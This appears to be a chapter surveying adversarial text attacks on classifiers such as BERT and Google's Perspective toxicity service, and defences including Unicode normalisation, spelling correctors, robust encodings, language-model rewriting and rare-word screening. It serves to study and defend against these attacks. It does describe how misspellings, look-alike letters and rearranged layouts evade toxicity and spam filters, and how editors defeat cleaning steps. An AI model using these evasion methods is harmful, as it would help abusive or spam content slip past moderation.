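A model that processes whole words treats almost every misspelling of "dreadful" as the same unknown word, so the editor gains little by trying more than one. BERT splits words into pieces, and each misspelling produces different pieces, so the editor can pick the misspelling that misleads it most. These edits also preserved a review's sentiment more reliably than most word swaps. Human readers recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 misspelled reviews and 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

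### Early tests on public services

*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines four kinds of character edit with synonym swaps. The program ranks a text's sentences, then their words, by their effect on the classifier. For each word it chooses, it applies whichever of the five edits lowers confidence most. Against ten sentiment classifiers, most of them online services, it changed the label of 66% to 100% of long film reviews. In a sample, readers gave the original label to 94.9% of the edited texts and 95.5% of the unedited ones.

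In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Small spelling changes lowered the scores of nine sample comments from 79–91% to 2–20%. When the researchers instead negated the insults, writing that people were not stupid, the scores stayed at 65–84%. The scores evidently depended more on certain words than on what the comments meant. Nine hand-picked comments can't show how often such edits would have worked, and the result describes a model from 2017. Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

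Perspective's developers later built a model that reads raw bytes, the numbers that encode characters, and learns how to group them (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022, *A New Generation of Perspective API*). They tested it on comments in which they had replaced up to 50% of the letters, chosen at random, with look-alikes. Every model they tested got worse as the rate rose, but the byte model did best at every rate. After further training on comments with 30% of the letters disguised, its AUC returned to 0.86, its level on ordinary comments. A model with fixed word pieces ended up 2.1 points below its own starting level.

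This seems to contradict the finding that models that read characters are the easiest to mislead. The results probably differ because the studies chose their edits differently. Lees and colleagues changed letters at random, which tests whether a model can cope with noise. Pruthi and colleagues searched for the most damaging typo, and a model that distinguishes every spelling gives that search more distinct inputs to try.

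### Normalising characters

The simplest repair is Unicode normalisation, which gives equivalent characters the same code. Its mildest common form joins a letter and a separate accent into one character. A stronger form, NFKC, also turns variants such as extra-wide letters into ordinary ones. Neither form changes a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, because it is a different letter rather than a variant. The program needs an extra table to map look-alikes to one chosen letter, and another rule to delete invisible characters.

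If the table covers the edit, the program fully reverses it. In the toy model, "dreadful" regains its weight of -2.5 and confidence returns to 0.953. But the program doesn't change "draedful", because all of its letters are ordinary, so an editor who knows about this step loses only one of several kinds of edit.

Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. NFKC turns "x²" into "x2". Stripping accents makes the French words "pêcheur" (fisherman) and "pécheur" (sinner) identical. A table that maps look-alikes to Latin letters would corrupt Russian text by replacing some letters of a word and leaving the rest. Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how neighbouring letters join, so deleting them can change how a word looks or is spelled. It is safer to replace look-alikes only in words that mix two alphabets, and to keep invisible characters in scripts that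 need them.

Cleaning can also remove evidence of spam. Hummel and colleagues applied a fixed list of small changes to spam text messages, then repeated the test with a normalisation step before the classifier. Normalisation lowered the spam probability of several messages, although these generally stayed above the spam threshold. The exception was a message that the classifier had detected only after character substitutions raised its spam probability from near 0 to nearly 1, perhaps because digits inside words are common in spam. With normalisation, the probability stayed near 0 at every step, so the classifier missed the message even after the edits.

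The experiment used too few messages to show how common this side effect is, but its cause is simple. If spammers disguise words more often than other people do, a disguised word is a sign of spam, and repairing it removes that sign. An owner could keep this information by giving the classifier both the repaired text and the number of repairs.

### Restoring an unusual layout

Some edits change only the layout of words. In *VertAttack* (2024), a program found the most influential words in a text and rearranged them so that people could still read them but their letters were scattered through the string the classifier received. Readers correctly labeled 77 of 100 short film reviews in this layout and 81 of the originals. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 25.8%.

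The study tested each of three cleaning steps, first against edits made without knowledge of the step and then against edits that took it into account. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy.

| Cleaning step | Editor unaware of it | Editor prepared for it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove extra spaces | 59.8% | 9.4% |
| Rejoin letters into likely words | 62.8% | 8.2% |
| Reverse the rearrangement | 87.3% | 40.5% |

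The third step is an almost perfect defence in the first column, but in the second column no step brings accuracy back even to the 50% or so that guessing would achieve. With the first two steps, RoBERTa did worse than with no cleaning, although BERT did not. The prepared editor defeated the third step by adding clutter that disrupted the reversal and made the reviews slightly harder for people to read.

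Many websites collapse extra spaces and line breaks when they display a comment, which breaks the layout, so human readers can't make out the words either.

### Correcting the spelling

A spelling corrector replaces misspelled words in a text with dictionary words. When Li and colleagues passed their edited film reviews through a commercial spelling checker, the attack's success rate against five classifiers fell from 70–100% to 21–32%. The checker repaired fewer than 10% of the synonym swaps, which contain no spelling mistakes. As in the first column of the table above, the program had chosen its edits before the checker was in place. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by using more synonyms.

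Pruthi and colleagues built a spelling corrector that runs before the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. Swapping inner letters doesn't change this representation, so "draedful" and "dreadful" are represented identically. A recurrent network then processes the representations in order and predicts the intended words, using context to distinguish similar ones.

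The network has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. Three rules for handling other words are to leave them unchanged, pass them to a second network with a vocabulary of 78,000 words, or replace them with a neutral word, "a". The table compares these rules with other defences for BERT. In these tests, the attack searched for the typo that did the most harm with the defence in place.

| Defence | No typos | One typo | Two typos |
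|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Corrector, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Corrector, second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Corrector, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training barely helped, because what the model learned about typos in some words didn't carry over to others. A corrector has an easier task, since each typo in its training data is paired with the right word.

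BERT was more robust with the neutral-word version of the corrector, which got 10.6% of words wrong in heavily misspelled text, than with the most accurate version, which used a second network and got 6.9% wrong. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. They apply every allowed typo to one word, count how many different inputs then reach the classifier, and divide by the number of typos. For BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words passed through unchanged, 14.7% with the second network and 11.3% with the neutral word. The neutral-word version therefore gives an editor the fewest different inputs to choose from.

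Substituting the neutral word does the most harm when the original word is a name. In a test where BERT judged whether the two sentences in each of 200 pairs meant the same thing, the corrector lowered accuracy on text without typos from 89.0% to 84.0% because it altered correctly spelled names. With two typos, accuracy was 82.5% with the corrector and 31.0% without one. The corrector therefore helps overall if most texts contain hostile typos but hurts if hardly any do. Hosseini and colleagues warn that spelling correction may also cause false alarms in toxicity filters, for example by turning an unfamiliar surname into an insult.

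Dialect poses the same problem as names. A Scottish reviewer's only word of praise for a film may be "braw", which means excellent. A corrector trained on standard English could change it to "brow", which would remove the praise from the review.

### Giving similar spellings one code

A spelling corrector has to infer which word the writer meant, and an editor can look for typos that it will correct wrongly. "Boing", for example, could be "boring" or "boxing" with one letter missing. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) avoids choosing between such words by giving words that share a possible typo the same code. If "boring", "boxing" and "boing" all become "boring" before classification, changing either word to "boing" doesn't affect the model's input.

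The price is obvious from the example, since a review of a boxing film now looks like a review of a boring one. Chains of words make it worse. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but each shares one with the rare word "abet", so a rule that always merges such pairs puts all three together. Jones and colleagues therefore score each grouping on two qualities. Stability is high when the typos of a word lead to few different codes, and fidelity is high when common words keep separate codes. They start with every word in its own group and keep merging the pair of groups that most improves

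0.3 × fidelity + 0.7 × stability,

until no merger helps. Common words such as "at" and "about" can then stay apart, at the price of some ambiguity about the typos of "abet". The program gives a typo the code of the most common word it could have come from.

In these tests, an attacker could make one typo in every word of a text but could not change a word's first or last letter. Under this rule, a short film review has about 10^97 possible versions on average. For 66% of the reviews, all these versions have the same code, and most of the others have only a few codes, so a program can check every code. The last column of the table therefore gives guaranteed accuracy for the two encodings. For the other defences, it gives the accuracy after a quick search for harmful typos, and the worst typos could lower it further. All these figures are averages over six language tasks.

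| Defence for BERT | No typos | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% (search) |
| Training on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% (search) |
| Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% (search) |
| Encoding, all words with shared typos merged | 72.7% | 70.0% (guaranteed) |
| Encoding, balanced groups | 76.1% | 71.3% (guaranteed) |

With the corrector, BERT's accuracy on film reviews stayed at 68% or more when an editor could make two typos, but it was 53.2% when the editor could make a typo in every word. The balanced encoding guarantees 80.7% accuracy on the same reviews.

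Knowing about the encoding doesn't help an editor who stays within the allowed typos, because the check has already covered them all. The guarantee doesn't cover a changed first letter, two typos in one word or a synonym. The encoding also lowers accuracy on ordinary text by 10.1 points, a large loss for an owner who sees few deliberate misspellings.

The encoding loses unusual words most often. Its vocabulary consists of the 100,000 most frequent words in a collection of American English that also appear in a standard embedding table. If a string is neither in this list nor one typo away from a word in it, the program replaces the string with a blank. This would remove many foreign names and dialect words, and all text in another script unless someone built a new vocabulary for it. But an owner can build the encoding once and reuse it for every task in the same language.

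### Rewriting with a language model

Language models can repair more than spelling. In an approach often called purification, a model rewrites suspicious text to make it more natural before it goes to the classifier. DISP, an early example, uses one BERT model to pick out words that look altered and another to estimate the original words. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, tested it on film reviews edited by PWWS, the attack that weights each word's saliency by the effect of its best substitute. DISP raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 68.7% on long reviews and from 57.4% to 71.0% on short ones.

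DISP's repairs were not always accurate. In "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which changed RoBERTa's prediction from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. DISP then replaced "impertinent" with "little", left "odoriferous" unchanged and changed "a" to "the". RoBERTa returned to the correct positive label with 79.3% confidence, even though DISP had restored neither original word.

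*MaskPure*, a newer method, hides words at random instead of trying to find the altered ones, fills the gaps with a masked language model, and combines the classifier's predictions for several such versions. A large language model could go further and rewrite the whole text in plain, standard English. This would probably turn "draedful" back into "dreadful" and might also replace "odoriferous" with a more common word. But a careful rewrite wouldn't need to change "dire" or "slow", which are ordinary words in a grammatical sentence.

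Rewriting is also the repair most likely to change what an honest writer said. A masked model can fill a gap with the opposite of the hidden word, as BAE's substitutes showed. Llama's plain paraphrases of invented life stories flipped about a third of them to "truthful", although the paraphrases weren't meant to mislead a classifier. Rewriting every story before classification would have caused those errors even without an attack. Retraining the classifier on rewritten texts might reduce the problem, but it couldn't restore clues that the rewriting had removed. Rewriting would also replace a dialect speaker's style in a review, and it might soften the opinions.

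An editor who knows about the rewriter can run each edit through it and keep the edits that still lower the classifier's confidence. Random rewriting makes this search harder because the same text gets a different score each time. This can make the defence look stronger in tests than it is, much as random masking did. In a fair test, the editor would average the score over many rewrites before choosing the next edit. Rewriters that follow written instructions may also mistake a sentence in the text for an instruction.

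### Flagging rare words

Screening only has to detect that a text has been altered, not recover the original. Mozes and colleagues propose a four-step method called frequency-guided word substitution, which relies on the tendency of search algorithms to replace common words with rare ones.

1. It finds every word that appears in the classifier's training data less often than a set threshold.
2. For each of these words, it looks up similar words in a thesaurus and an embedding table, and puts in the most frequent one if that is more common than the original.
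3. It classifies both versions and measures how far confidence in the first version's label has dropped.
4. It flags the text if the drop exceeds a second threshold, γ.

In symbols, if X is the text as it arrived, X′ the version with common words and y the label the classifier gave to X, the program flags X when

P(y | X) − P(y | X′) > γ.

The model labels the toy review with "dire" and "slow" positive with a confidence of 0.574. If "dire" appears 12 times in the training reviews, "dreadful" 400 times and "slow" 1,000 times, then with a frequency threshold of 100, only "dire" is rare enough to replace. Replacing it with "dreadful" lowers the score from +0.3 to -1.8 and confidence in "positive" to 0.142. This drop of 0.432 exceeds γ, set here at 0.2, so the program flags the review. The original wording, with "dreadful" and "boring", contains no rare words that affect the score, so it passes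 unchanged.

The table gives results for RoBERTa. "Accuracy restored" is its accuracy on the edited reviews after the program has put in the common words.

| Reviews and attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy restored | Successful edits flagged | Unedited reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, genetic algorithm | 47.7% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| Long, PWWS | 41.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 9.3% |
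| Short, genetic algorithm | 40.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 11.4% |
| Short, PWWS | 57.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 11.4% |

This rule restored more accuracy than DISP in all four cases, and it recovered the exact words "smart" and "sweet" in the romantic comedy review. Replacing rare words in unedited reviews lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on long reviews and 1.8 on short ones. An owner could therefore apply the substitution to every text and skip the flagging.

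Flagging is harder to use because most texts have not been edited to fool the classifier. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 long reviews contain successful PWWS edits. The program would flag about 76 of them, along with 921 (9.3%) of the other 9,900, so only about one flagged review in 13 would be an adversarial example. Mozes and colleagues tested equal numbers of edited and unedited reviews, and with that mix about eight in nine flagged reviews would be adversarial examples. A site that rejected every flagged text would mostly reject unedited writing by people with large vocabularies, so it is better to send flagged texts to a human reader.

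### Why people's edits are harder to flag

The method should catch fewer edits made by people, whose substitutes were on average only 1.8 times rarer than the words they replaced, compared with 12 times for TextFooler. If the original word appears 900 times in the training data, a typical human substitute appears about 500 times and a typical TextFooler substitute 75 times. With a threshold of 100, the program replaces the TextFooler substitute but never examines the human one. Suppose an editor changes "dreadful" to "weak" in the toy review, and "weak" is a common word with a weight of -0.4. It affects the score exactly as "dire" did, but the program finds nothing to replace, so the measured drop is zero.

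This is a prediction from averages. Some people do choose rare words, and "dire" could occur to anyone.

An algorithm can avoid rare words too if its designer knows about the screen. In a preliminary experiment, Mozes and colleagues limited attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words. The attacks became much less successful because they had fewer words to choose from. A screen can thus reduce the damage even when it flags nothing, by ruling out the edits that work best. That benefit is likely to be smaller against people, who already prefer common words. Mozes and colleagues left open how well the screen would detect edits that barely change word frequency.

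### Flagging repeated attempts

An owner can also screen a user's sequence of submissions, not just each text separately. Hosseini and colleagues suggest temporarily blocking users after repeated failures, which would interrupt the trial and error that most edits depend on. A search algorithm would be conspicuous because it makes hundreds or thousands of queries for one review. People need far fewer attempts, so their activity looks more like ordinary behaviour. Edits found on a surrogate model may need only one submission, in which case this screening would not detect them.

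A limit on attempts affects honest writers who try again, but it doesn't reduce accuracy for people who submit a text once, as deliberately wrong answers from the classifier would. Someone whose praise for a "brutal" thriller keeps getting removed may reword it five times in ten minutes, and the record of those attempts looks much like the record of someone disguising an insult.
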